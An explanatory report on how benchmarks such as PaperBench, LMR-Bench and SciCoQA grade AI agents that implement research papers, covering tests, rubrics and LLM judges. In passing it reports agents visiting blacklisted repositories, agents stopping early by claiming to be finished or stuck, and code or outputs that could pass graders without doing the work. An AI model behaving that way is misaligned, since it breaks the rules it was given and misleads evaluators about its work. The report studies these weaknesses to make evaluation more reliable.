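The reasoning-graph scores also don't track whether the code works. With the full scaffold, o3-mini at high effort had the highest reasoning-graph accuracy and the lowest execution accuracy, while Claude came fifth of eight on the graph and first on execution. Claude's graph score of 0.794 is reasonable evidence that its functions contained most of the paper's steps and passed data between them in roughly the right order. It doesn't show whether each step performed the right operation, which is where the errors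 lie in code that runs but is wrong.

The benchmark also uses CodeBLEU, which scores how closely the generated code resembles the reference in text and structure. It has a similar weakness, since code that sums can differ from code that averages by a single word and so receive a similar score.

### Crashes and wrong outputs

Code can fail an equivalence test by crashing or by running and returning a different result. Xiang and colleagues report how often the code crashed. They call these crashes syntax errors, but with the scaffold most of them came from misusing the repository's own functions and variables. Subtracting the crash rate and the average execution accuracy from 100% gives the share of functions that ran but failed a test, assuming the crash rates average over the same models and settings as the table above.

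| Setting | Crashed | Ran but failed a test | Passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | 80.3% | 14.3% | 5.4% |
| Code component only | 29.4% | 49.6% | 21.0% |
| Full scaffold | 24.9% | 51.6% | 23.5% |

The scaffold got far more functions to run, but the share of running functions that passed rose only from about 27% without a scaffold to 31% with the full one. The functions that ran without help were probably on easier tasks, so the scaffold may have improved correctness more than these percentages suggest. Still, with the full scaffold, a function was about twice as likely to run and return a wrong output as to crash.

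The middle column counts more than unfaithful implementations. Xiang and colleagues attribute the failures that aren't crashes either to differences in how the code implements the algorithm or to information that the paper omits or contradicts, but they don't say how many failures fall into each group. DeepSeek-V3 improved a lot when it received the missing information, which suggests that the second group is substantial.

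According to Hans and Bilionis, ResearchCodeBench turns recent machine learning papers into executable implementation challenges. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI across the research process, reports that the benchmark has 212 tasks and that the best reported model reached 37.3%. It also reports that 58.6% of the errors were semantic, meaning that the code ran but implemented the wrong algorithm or behaviour. The survey covers work up to June 2026, but for SciReplicate-Bench it quotes the 39% that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored in 2025, so its figures are better read as early results than as the limit of what agents can do now.

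Work outside paper replication has found a similar pattern. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data science code, classified the solutions from all its models by the first test each one failed. It found that 45.4% were correct, 32.9% gave a wrong answer, 20.4% had a runtime error and 1.3% exceeded the time limit, so wrong answers made up 60% of the failures. In *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), agents rewrote existing software, and tests checked whether it still behaved correctly. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 produced code that built every time but passed only 48.2% of the tests. Code that builds can still crash when it runs, so some of the failed tests were probably crashes.

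### LMR-Bench

*LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, EMNLP, November 2025) is a similar benchmark built from 23 papers on language models. For each of its 28 tasks, annotators removed the body of one or more functions from a working repository and asked a model to restore the missing code from the paper. They wrote only about three test cases per task, drawn from the original datasets, and the model had to pass all of them. *RECLAIM* describes a variant called AutoExperiment, which removes up to five functions from the repositories of four papers to vary how much code the agent starts with.

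Not every task in LMR-Bench has a single right answer, so the annotators chose a suitable comparison for each. For loss functions and other optimisation tasks, they compared numerical values. For prompt-writing tasks, they accepted text that scored above a threshold on BERTScore, which uses a language model to estimate how similar two texts are in meaning. Passing a prompt-writing task therefore shows only that the output resembles the expected text.

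One of the failures is a good example of runnable-but-wrong code. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a language model on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. Let $h$ be how much more strongly the model favours the preferred response than it did before this training, measured in log probabilities. The loss is

$$L = -\log s(\beta h),$$

where $s$ is the sigmoid function and $\beta$ is a setting that is typically between 0.1 and 0.5. An agent running o4-mini divided by $\beta$ instead of multiplying. If $\beta = 0.1$ and $h = 2$, the correct loss is about 0.598, but the agent's version gives about 0.000000002. Training would treat this pair as already learned and take almost nothing more from it. The code runs normally, and at $\beta = 1$ it returns the same values as the correct version, so a test that used only that setting would pass it.

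An agent running GPT-4o failed on a related loss, TDPO, which has two variants controlled by a switch. Among other mistakes, its function ignored the switch. If the function had computed the default variant correctly but still ignored the switch, it would have passed a test that used only the default.

The reference code for TDPO also has a detail that comparing outputs can't check. In one variant, the code treats one quantity in the loss as a constant when computing the gradient used to update the model. This changes the gradient but not the value of the loss. For example, at $w = 3$, $w \times w$ is 9 whether or not one factor is treated as a constant, but the slope is 6 if both factors can vary and 3 if only one can. An agent that didn't treat the quantity as a constant would compute the right loss but train a different model. To catch that, a test would have to compare gradients as well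 as outputs.

Yan and colleagues also had experts read the generated functions. For each model, the table shows how many of the 28 tasks had code that passed every test and how many had code that the experts judged completely correct. In the prompted setting, the model received the paper and relevant code in a single prompt. In the agent setting, it worked through the repository itself using the OpenHands scaffold.

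| Model | Prompted: passed the tests | Prompted: experts' judgement | Agent: passed the tests | Agent: experts' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The tests and the experts must have disagreed in both directions. At least four of the functions that GPT-4o wrote when prompted passed the tests but didn't satisfy the experts, and at least one that o4-mini wrote as an agent satisfied the experts but failed a test. These counts are minimums because they come from totals, where disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. Yan and colleagues found that the experts sometimes accepted the logic of an unfamiliar but plausible solution even when its output was wrong.

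The agents passed the tests on only two to four fewer tasks than the prompted models, and the experts saw almost no difference between them. The prompted models had an advantage because the researchers had already picked out the relevant code from other files for them. Yan and colleagues attribute 43.1% of the agents' errors to incomplete understanding of the problem, 27.6% to fragile code and 13.8% to failures to find or use code in other files. These causes don't separate crashes from silent mistakes, because code with a misunderstood formula usually runs, while fragile code may run or crash.

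### Checking the tests themselves

Because the result depends so much on the test cases, some benchmark builders have also checked the tests. For *SciCodePile* (2026), a benchmark of scientific code with automatically generated tests, reviewers examined 40 of the 200 tasks by hand. In 34 of them, the tests fully matched the task description and accepted the reference implementation. The reviewers' category for minor problems included missing checks of edge cases, such as the padding in the loss example.

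A more demanding check is to run the tests on deliberately broken code. For the loss function, a researcher could write one version that sums and another that takes the median. The original would pass good tests and the other two would fail, but all three would pass a test with a batch of one.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) uses this method to measure how well models write tests, on 17 tasks from finite element analysis, which solves physical equations by dividing an object into small pieces. A set of tests succeeds only if it accepts the reference implementation and rejects every designated faulty version. The models also have to implement the functions, each in a single attempt without a scaffold.

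| Model | Successful tests | Correct implementations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.3% | 54.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.6% | 78.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.9% | 87.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.8% | 68.2% |

These implementation scores are much higher than the 2025 results on SciReplicate-Bench, but the tasks come from a different field and don't start from a machine learning paper, so the gap doesn't measure progress on replication. The test-writing scores are more relevant to agents that implement papers, because an agent without a reference implementation often has to write its own tests. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the most correct implementations, but half of its test sets either rejected correct code or missed a known mistake.

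## How does PaperBench grade the replication of a whole paper?

PaperBench, which Starace and colleagues released in April 2025, grades a replication with a rubric. The rubric is a weighted tree of requirements, and each leaf requirement, meaning one with no others beneath it, gets a pass or a fail. An equivalence test needs a function with known inputs and outputs, but two faithful repositories can divide the work into entirely different files and functions. A whole paper may also contain several methods, many baselines and pages of settings, and no single output would cover all of them.

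### The task and the rules

The agent receives one of the 20 papers as a PDF and as plain text, together with the addendum of clarifications and a file of instructions. It must then write code from scratch to reproduce the paper's main experiments. Starace and colleagues estimate that each replication would take a human expert at least several days. In their own experiments, they gave the agent one A10 GPU (a mid-range graphics processor for data centres), internet access, and $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's models in case a paper's experiments needed them. PaperBench sets no limit on time or computing power, but Starace and colleagues ask anyone who reports a score to describe the resources the agent had.

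The agent doesn't see the rubric. According to its instructions, it gets partial credit, weighted by importance to the paper's main contributions, and should decide for itself what to do first. Experiments that appear only in an appendix don't count, but settings given there do if they belong to an experiment in the main text. The score therefore depends partly on whether the agent can tell which parts of a paper matter.

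The agent may browse the web, but each paper has a blacklist that includes the authors' repository and any other replications online. Starace and colleagues used a simple program to search the agents' logs for blacklisted addresses, then checked the hits by hand. They found violations in 10 of 646 runs and set those scores to 0. A log search can't detect code that a model memorised during training. The authors' code is online for almost all the papers, and Starace and colleagues warn that memorisation could inflate the scores of later models. They thought it unlikely to have affected the models they tested, because the papers were so recent.

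### Running the code on a fresh machine

The agent submits a repository whose top level contains reproduce.sh, a script that installs whatever the code needs and then runs the experiments. When the agent's time is up, the evaluators copy the repository to a new virtual machine with an A10 GPU and run the script there. A log file, reproduce.log, records the run, and the grader can inspect any tables, plots or other files that the script creates.

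The instructions illustrate this with a toy paper whose only finding is that the word "strawberry" contains three r's. The example submission has a short Python program that counts the r's and saves the answer to a file, and a reproduce.sh script that installs Python and runs the program. The submission earns credit for the counting program, for the script's run of it, and for the 3 in the output file.

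Starting from a clean machine exposes code that works only where the agent wrote it, for example because the agent installed a package by hand and never added it to the script. It also separates results that the script generates from numbers that the agent typed into a results file beforehand. But the grader has to read the program to catch one that writes "3" without counting anything, because it would still create a new file with the right answer.

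In the 2025 experiments, the evaluators allowed each script up to 12 hours, but the scripts took 5.5 minutes on average. Many of the papers report training several models, so a typical submission probably ran only a small part of the experiments it was supposed to reproduce.

### Three types of requirement

Every leaf has one of three types:

- A Code Development leaf asks whether the source code appears to contain a correct implementation of something.
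- An Execution leaf asks whether running reproduce.sh carried out a particular step.
- A Result Match leaf asks whether the outputs contain evidence of a particular result from the paper.

One of the 20 papers is about forecasting which examples a language model will forget after an update. One of its Code Development leaves requires code that generates a model's predictions on a specific dataset and scores them. An Execution leaf requires that a simplified version of the forecasting method has been run on every configuration in one of the paper's tables, with its scores recorded. A Result Match leaf requires the recorded scores to show that removing one term from the method lowers its average score in every setup. This leaf requires a trend rather than an exact number, and the agent's instructions also allow "a reasonable margin of error".

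The grader sees different files for each type.

| Files | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readme and other documentation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source code | Yes | Yes | No |
| reproduce.sh | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| reproduce.log | No | Yes | Yes |
| Files created by the run | No | No | Yes |

For a Code Development leaf, the grader sees no logs or results, so it has to read the code to notice, for example, that the agent divided by a setting where the paper multiplies. For a Result Match leaf, the grader sees the outputs but not the source code, so a pass is no evidence of how the program obtained the number. A program that writes "3" without counting could pass the result leaf but should fail the code leaf.

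Starace and colleagues write that a simpler rubric could consist of result leaves alone, because matching the results replicates a paper by definition. This is reasonable if replication means recovering the findings, but faithfulness also depends on the method that produced them. A rubric could also consist of code leaves alone, because correct code would run and produce the expected results, but nobody can fully establish that code is correct without running it. Using all three types partly protects the grader against misreading the code, and gives the agent credit for progress towards a result it doesn't reach.

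The rubrics for the 20 papers have 8,316 leaves in total, of which 3,674 concern code, 4,076 execution and 566 results. One paper, on training neural networks to solve differential equations, accounts for 1,815 of the execution leaves. Without it, code leaves would make up 56% of the total. These counts are a poor guide to how much each type contributes to the score, because a leaf's influence depends on its weight and on how many others share its branch. The smallest rubric has 69 leaves, worth on average about 1.4% of that paper's score each, while the largest has 1,963, worth about 0.05% each.

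### A leaf from a real rubric

One of the papers introduces functional reward encodings, or FRE, a way of training a reinforcement learning agent so it can pursue new goals without further training. The top entry of its rubric is that the paper has been reproduced. The levels below it narrow to implementing the necessary methods, then the FRE architecture, then its encoder-decoder network, and then the encoder. The binning leaf mentioned earlier is under the encoder, and it requires that "the input scalar reward is discretized into 32 bins" by rescaling, multiplying and rounding down.

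If rewards range from −1 to 1, a reward of 0.5 becomes 0.75 after rescaling to between 0 and 1, and it goes into bin 24 because $0.75 \times 32 = 24$. An agent that used 16 bins or skipped the rescaling would clearly fail this requirement. The requirement is this specific because Starace and colleagues kept dividing entries until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each leaf in under 15 minutes.

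Even so, the leaf is ambiguous about the highest possible reward, which rescales to exactly 1 and so goes in bin $1 \times 32 = 32$. Because the lowest bin is number 0, bin 32 would be a 33rd bin. A programmer might put the highest reward in bin 31 instead, which keeps the total at 32 but departs from the formula. A sensible grader would probably accept either version, but a very literal one could fail both.

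### How the marks become a score

A language model, called the LLM judge, marks each leaf separately, because grading one submission by hand took experts tens of hours. A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. The score of every entry higher up is then the weighted average of the entries directly below it:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i S_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Here $S_i$ is the score of the $i$-th entry below and $w_i$ is its weight. The rubric's writers set each weight by hand to reflect the entry's importance relative to its siblings, regardless of how hard it is to implement. The calculation repeats up the tree, and the score at the top is the submission's Replication Score. An agent's main result on the benchmark is the unweighted average of its Replication Scores across papers. As Hu and colleagues, who also used the benchmark, note, leaf scores are first combined into one score per paper, so a paper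 with 1,963 leaves counts no more than a paper with 69.

Take a small invented rubric with one branch for each type of requirement.

| Branch | Weight | Leaves passed | Branch score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 3 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Execution | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Results | 1 | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | | | 3.25 |

If the leaves within each branch have equal weight, the Replication Score is $3.25/6$, or about 0.54. Real rubrics tend to branch by the parts of the paper and mix the three types further down, but the arithmetic is the same.

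### A high score with the wrong loss

Suppose the paper's contribution is a new loss function, and the four code leaves are the data pipeline, the network, the learning-rate schedule and the loss. If the agent gets the first three right but writes an ordinary loss, it scores 0.54. Another agent that implements the new loss correctly but gets the learning-rate schedule wrong, with the same marks elsewhere, also scores 0.54, even though only the second submission contains the paper's method.

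The loss leaf has a quarter of the code branch's weight, and the code branch has half of the total, so the leaf is worth one eighth of the score. A submission that failed only this leaf would score 0.875 without implementing the paper's contribution. This could happen if the ordinary loss performed almost as well as the new one, because result leaves that allow a margin of error might then pass. Similarly, the network with a sigmoid on its scale came within 1.5 points of the correct FiLM model.

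The execution leaves add a further complication because judges could grade them differently. One leaf might require the script to have trained the network with the new loss. A strict judge would fail it because no such training happened, while a lenient judge would see a completed training run in the log and pass it. The order of a rubric's entries shows that later ones depend on earlier ones, but Starace and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show which earlier entries each one needs. They suggest adding explicit dependencies in future rubrics. If the training leaf depended on the loss leaf, one serious mistake would automatically lower the agent's score more.

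PaperBench currently guards against this with weights. If the rubric's writer gave the loss leaf a weight of 6 and the other three code leaves a weight of 1 each, the code branch would score $3/9$ and the whole submission 0.33 instead of 0.54. The agent that missed only the learning-rate schedule would score 0.61. The scores would then separate the two agents, but only if the rubric's writer anticipated how much the loss mattered.

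*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of this weakness called failure score retention. It is the largest fraction of the score that a response can keep after failing exactly one core requirement and satisfying all the others. If the loss is the only core requirement in the invented rubric, the measure is 0.875 with equal weights and 0.67 with the heavier weight on the loss.

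Aich and colleagues also compared weights with importance in expert-written rubrics from GDPval, which tests models on professional work, and Terminal-Bench, which tests them on command-line tasks. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the requirements that a panel considered less essential tended to carry more weight. The panel was five expert personas played by GPT-5.5, so the finding depends on that model's ratings of importance. It also doesn't show that PaperBench has the same fault, since the papers' authors helped to set its priorities. But it makes it harder to assume that experts will give enough weight to the most important requirement.

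Another precaution is to report how often agents succeed almost completely. *PaperBenchX* (UniPat AI, 2026) does this for 93 papers from fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics, using rubrics much like PaperBench's. Alongside the average score, it reports a "full rate", the share of tasks on which the agent scores above 0.9. Average scores for its ten combinations of model and scaffold ranged from 27.5% to 59.1%, but the best full rate was 14%, or 13 tasks. There were 71 tasks that none of the ten combinations fully reproduced. The average near 60% mostly reflected incomplete work, rather than near-perfect work on some papers and failure on the rest.

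A threshold of 0.9 would catch the missing loss in the invented rubric with equal weights, since the submission scores 0.875. It wouldn't always catch such an error in practice. The median task in *PaperBenchX* has 38 requirements, so an agent could fail three of average weight and still count as having fully reproduced the paper. To find out whether a submission contains the paper's loss, a reader has to look up the mark PaperBench records for that leaf, because the average doesn't show it.

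### The case for partial credit

PaperBench gives partial credit, which makes small improvements visible and shows which parts of the work an agent can't yet do. An all-or-nothing score would be easy to interpret, but every agent that Starace and colleagues tested would have scored zero on every paper, and so would the human experts. A model that wrote most of a working codebase would have received the same score as one that stopped after creating a readme.

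The submission without the paper's contribution can still be useful, so in that respect it makes sense that it earns a good deal of credit. A researcher who receives a repository with the right data pipeline, baselines and metrics but the wrong loss may need only an hour to fix it, provided they know the loss is wrong. They would have far more to do if they received only a correct loss function.

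Averaging also makes the score less sensitive to the judge's mistakes. PaperBench rubrics have 416 leaves on average. If a judge marked each leaf correctly 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, a perfect submission would pass all 416 only about 1.5% of the time. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the result would depend mostly on the judge. The same errors would lower the average score by about one percentage point.

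These are good reasons to use the average for comparing agents or following progress over time. But a score of 80% or 90% isn't enough to decide whether to trust a particular implementation, because the agent may have lost marks on the method itself.

### The 2025 scores

Starace and colleagues tested six models in their main experiment, with three runs on each paper and a limit of 12 hours per run. They had hoped to include Claude 3.7 Sonnet but couldn't complete the runs because their access to the model was limited. The basic scaffold, BasicAgent, let a model use its tools in a loop until it ended the run or ran out of time. Three of the models also ran with IterativeAgent, which removed the option to finish early and repeatedly prompted the model to take only the next step.

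| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2% | Not tested |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |

The study's headline figure is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 21.0% in the main experiment, although o1 scored higher with the other scaffold. All of these models are old by 2026 standards, so the scores are a baseline for measuring progress but don't show what agents can do now.

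The scaffold affected scores as much as the model did. With BasicAgent, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently stopped early, claiming that it had finished or had met a problem it couldn't solve. A revised scaffold that removed the option to stop and changed the prompts nearly doubled o1's score but lowered Claude's by almost five points. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompts happened to suit OpenAI's models better, and they think Claude might have beaten o1 if removing the option to stop had been the only change. A low Replication Score can therefore mean that the agent misunderstood the paper or that it stopped too soon.

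Scores also varied greatly between papers and between runs. With BasicAgent, Claude averaged 41.4% on a paper about estimating the parameters of simulations and 5.4% on one about reinforcement learning. With IterativeAgent, o3-mini scored 68.0%, 54.2% and 14.4% in three attempts at the same paper. Starace and colleagues give Claude's 21.0% a standard error of 0.8 points for variation between repeated runs. A different selection of similar papers could easily have moved the average by two points or more, judging by the spread of Claude's scores over the 20 papers. The scores they list for Claude on individual papers average 19.8% rather than 21.0%, but this small discrepancy doesn't change the ranking.

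Results from other versions of the benchmark need similar care. Inspect Evals, a collection of AI tests maintained with the UK government, includes a port of PaperBench that was still unfinished in December 2025. The port also runs each submission in a fresh environment, but by default it gives the agent 6 hours and 100 messages. Its documentation recommends using the same judge model for every agent in a comparison, since changing the judge could change the scores of identical submissions.

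### The human baseline

For comparison, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who held a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. They collected three independent attempts at each of four papers and assigned participants to the papers they felt most confident about. The participants worked part-time with the same materials as the agents and similar hardware. They could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, but not the blacklisted websites. After a week, the researchers graded the attempts and asked only the person with the best attempt at each paper to continue for up to three more weeks.

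One of these longer attempts ended after 24 hours of work, which left three papers for the main comparison. The best human attempts on those papers averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. The hours include time when participants' experiments ran unattended. Starace and colleagues' summary for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning rounds these figures to 41% and 27%. The 27% covers only these three papers, so it doesn't contradict the 21.0% for all 20.

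Starace and colleagues let o1 work for 36 hours and graded its repository at several points. The model was ahead of the humans early on because it wrote a lot of code in the first hour, but it improved little after that. The humans started slowly, perhaps because they were reading the paper, and overtook it after about a day. Over all 20 papers, extending o1's time from 12 to 36 hours raised its score only from 24.4% to 26.0%.

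The comparison favored the humans because it used the best of three people's results on each paper, while o1's figures appear to be averages over its runs. With only three papers, the size of the gap is also very uncertain. The more durable finding may be that specialists with two days of working time, help from AI assistants and a choice of paper satisfied well under half of the weighted requirements. A score of 40% in 2025 was therefore a strong result, and 100% was not a realistic standard for a few days' work.

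### PaperBench Code-Dev

PaperBench Code-Dev is a cheaper variant that grades only the written code. The evaluators don't run reproduce.sh, and the judge grades only the Code Development leaves. The agent doesn't need a GPU because it isn't expected to train anything.

With IterativeAgent, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark. Its average on the full benchmark's code leaves was 43.3%, almost identical to its Code-Dev score, so the shorter task didn't make it better at implementing papers. The lower overall score came from the execution and result leaves, which Code-Dev omits.

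Starace and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between o1's scores on the two versions, which they describe as weak. Squaring it gives 0.23, so differences in the Code-Dev score account for about 23% of the variation in the full score. They also fitted a line to the scores:

$$\text{full score} = 0.45 \times \text{Code-Dev score} + 0.05.$$

For a Code-Dev score of 0.60, the line predicts a full score of 0.32, but with a correlation this low, the actual score could be far from that. The correlation also comes from only one model, so it doesn't show whether Code-Dev would rank different models in the same order as the full benchmark, which is what most users want to know. Starace and colleagues recommend Code-Dev only as a noisy first indication.

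Code-Dev is useful for measuring faithfulness because it focuses on the code leaves, which most directly test whether the repository implements the method. A missing package or a script that runs out of time might lower the score on the full benchmark but should not affect Code-Dev. However, a repository can score 100% on Code-Dev without being able to run, and the judge's reading of the code is the only check on whether an equation is right.

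Later work, including Hu and colleagues' tests of ReproAgent, still uses Code-Dev. A later system that scores 60% or 70% on Code-Dev has improved much less than it would seem next to the original study's 21.0%, because o1 had already scored 43.4% on this version.

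## How accurately can a language model judge faithfulness by reading code?

PaperBench's LLM judge, SimpleJudge, marks each Code Development leaf by reading the submission's code without running it. Starace and colleagues compared its marks with those of human graders.

### How SimpleJudge grades one leaf

For a code leaf, SimpleJudge works as follows:

1. A filter keeps the submission's source code, documentation and configuration files, and drops folders of installed packages.
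2. If the remaining files fit in the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once) with 10,000 tokens to spare, the model receives all of them. If they don't fit, it sees only the file names, ranks them by relevance to the requirement, and receives up to ten of the highest-ranked files.
3. The model also receives the paper, the addenda, the requirement and some of the rubric entries that come before it.
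4. It describes what a correct implementation should look like, compares the files with that description, and explains whether they meet the requirement.
5. GPT-4o converts the answer into a 1 or a 0 with a short summary of the reasoning.

For the FRE paper's binning leaf, the model should write down the binning steps it expects before looking for them in the encoder's code.

The ranking in the second step is a weak point because the model chooses files by name before reading them. For example, if film.py contains a FiLM layer but calls a helper in utils.py that applies a sigmoid, a judge that reads only film.py could easily miss the sigmoid and pass the layer. Even with the right file, the judge must infer what the code does from the text alone.

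### Testing the judge against human graders

Researchers usually measure a judge of this kind with precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that are correct. Recall is the share of truly satisfied requirements that the judge passes. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Suppose a submission satisfies 40 of 100 requirements, and the judge passes 50, 36 of them correctly. The judge's precision is 36/50, or 0.72, its recall is 36/40, or 0.90, and its F1 is 0.80. A judge that passed everything would have perfect recall but a precision of only 0.40, so its F1 would be 0.57.

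F1 doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. If the judge in the example had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.72, its F1 would still be 0.80, but it would pass about 32 requirements instead of 50.

Starace and colleagues created a test set called JudgeEval from partial replications of five papers, four from PaperBench and one from its development set. They wrote some replications from scratch and made others by modifying the original authors' code. People graded every leaf by hand, and their grades served as the correct answers. The table gives each judge's F1, averaged over the papers.

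| Judge model | Overall | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random marks | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| o1-mini | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini for their main experiments because it was nearly as accurate as o1 and far cheaper. They consider its overall F1 of 0.83 good enough to use it in place of a human judge, although they say it is less accurate than an expert and can give different marks on different runs.

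The overall figure overstates how well the o3-mini judge assesses faithfulness. The judge scored 0.94 on result leaves but only 0.72 on code leaves, which test whether the program implements the method. Random marks would score 0.45 on code leaves, so the judge closed only about half the gap between chance and a perfect score. Result leaves are probably easier because the judge can compare recorded numbers with the paper's, and it can fail a leaf immediately if the submission produced no results. Starace and colleagues call 0.72 acceptable for tracking progress on code leaves. That seems fair for an average over thousands of leaves, but it's a poor basis for trusting the judge's mark on a single equation.

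### What judge errors do to a score

Consider a hypothetical judge that is right 80% of the time, both on requirements that the code satisfies and on those it doesn't. If the true pass rate is $p$, the judge correctly passes 80% of the satisfied requirements and wrongly passes 20% of the others:

$$\text{reported rate} = 0.8p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.$$

| True pass rate | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|
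| 90% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 32% |

The judge scores strong submissions too low and weak ones too high, so a true gap of 70 points shrinks to 42. For a submission that meets 50% of the requirements, the wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out. The individual marks are less reliable than the totals suggest. In the weakest submission, the judge passes 32 of every 100 requirements and 16 of those passes are wrong, so a pass on the paper's new loss function would be as likely to be wrong as right.

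A judge probably detects missing code much more easily than code that looks right but is wrong, so its error rates are likely to differ between submissions. If they were the same for every submission, the scores would still rank the agents correctly, and a researcher who knew the rates could correct the scores. For example, suppose two agents each satisfy half of the requirements, and the judge passes 90% of those. The first agent writes nothing for the other half, and the judge correctly fails 95% of these requirements. The second agent writes plausible but wrong code for them, and the judge correctly fails only 60%. The first agent's reported pass rate is 47.5% and the second's is 65%, although they are equally faithful.

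Some benchmarks try to guard against this in the judge's instructions. *SA-Bench* (2026), which scores how well reproduction code matches a paper's claims, tells its judge to prefer lower scores unless the claimed mechanism is visible in the code, and to keep scores low if the evidence is mostly placeholders, comments or toy code. These instructions should help the judge catch empty functions, but they are less likely to help it catch a complete, tidy DPO loss that divides by $\beta$ instead of multiplying. Starace and colleagues suggest testing judges on submissions designed to fool them.

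### Newer judges

The models used as judges in JudgeEval are now old. The best evidence on newer ones comes from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026), which gave 18 models an agent's output and one requirement at a time, then compared their judgments with human labels. Its 843 coding examples, which average 49,400 tokens, contain the full record of an agent's work in a repository.

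They report balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied and unsatisfied requirements. On the coding examples, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 86.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 85.0%. Human annotators averaged 90.5% against the final labels, so the best model was nearly as accurate as a person. With a judge that was right 89.4% of the time on both kinds of requirement, true pass rates of 90% and 20% would appear as about 82% and 26%, a clear improvement on the hypothetical judge above.

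However, these requirements concern things like whether the agent used its tools properly and followed the project's rules, and a judge can check many of them without understanding an equation. Peng and colleagues also removed about 6% of the original requirements because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify. The results show that recent models can check clear requirements against long records, but not how much these models would improve on the 0.72 for PaperBench's code leaves.

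The models made two main kinds of mistake. One was to accept partial evidence as full compliance. For example, a judge might see a FiLM layer and pass the code without checking what happened to the scale and shift. The other was to add a condition that the requirement didn't contain. For example, a judge could fail an agent for choosing L1 normalisation when the paper said only "normalise". On coding, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while the Gemini and Claude models were more permissive. On average, only about 21% of the errors overlapped between these models, so replacing one good judge with another can change many individual marks.

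*Beyond fabrication* (2026) compared two language model judges, the official one and a second one, on 30 submissions from AI research agents. The judges agreed on 82.3% of the rubric entries. Their kappa, which measures agreement after correcting for chance, was 0.51, where 1 is perfect. Each judge almost always gave the same marks when it regraded a submission, so the disagreement came from different standards rather than random variation. On one group of requirements, the second judge passed 12 submissions and the official judge passed 6, but both ranked the agents similarly, so the ranking was more trustworthy than the pass rates.

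Grading a requirement several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random mistakes. Peng and colleagues found that most of the gain came within three to five votes, because further votes can't fix an error that the model makes consistently. Asking about several requirements at once saves money but lowers accuracy. On coding examples, every model they tested did worse when judging four or five requirements together, often by more than ten points. SimpleJudge avoids this problem by grading one leaf requirement at a time.

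### Searching for discrepancies without a rubric

Most papers don't have a rubric, so a reviewer would like a model to read the paper and the code and report any conflicts. Baumgärtner and Gurevych used SciCoQA to test 22 models on this task, giving each model a paper and its repository and asking it to list the discrepancies. Another model, GPT-OSS 20B, decided whether anything on the list matched a known discrepancy. Its decisions had an F1 of 87.5% against the researchers' own.

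The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 real discrepancies (46.7%). If a repository contains only one discrepancy of this kind, even these models are more likely to miss it than find it, so a report of no discrepancies is weak evidence that the code is faithful.

When the models reported a discrepancy, they were often right. The table shows how three of them scored against the 129 discrepancies that Baumgärtner and Gurevych compiled for 20 papers.

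| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5 | 88.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 69.9% | 55.8% |

GPT-OSS 20B found the most discrepancies but also raised the most false alarms. It often failed to match variables that had different names in the paper and the code, or misread which branch of a program would run. GPT-5 made errors mainly because papers were ambiguous, or because it misread them or made wrong assumptions about library functions. The recall figures are probably too high, since the set of discrepancies leaves out any that all three models and the earlier human readers missed.

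The dataset also has 543 synthetic discrepancies, which GPT-5 created by making small changes to the code of 204 papers from computer science, physics, biology and other fields. GPT-5 found 70.0% of them, but it may have had an advantage because it wrote them. The models' scores on the real and synthetic cases correlated at 0.94, so the synthetic cases are useful for ranking models, even though scores on them overstate how many real errors a model would find.

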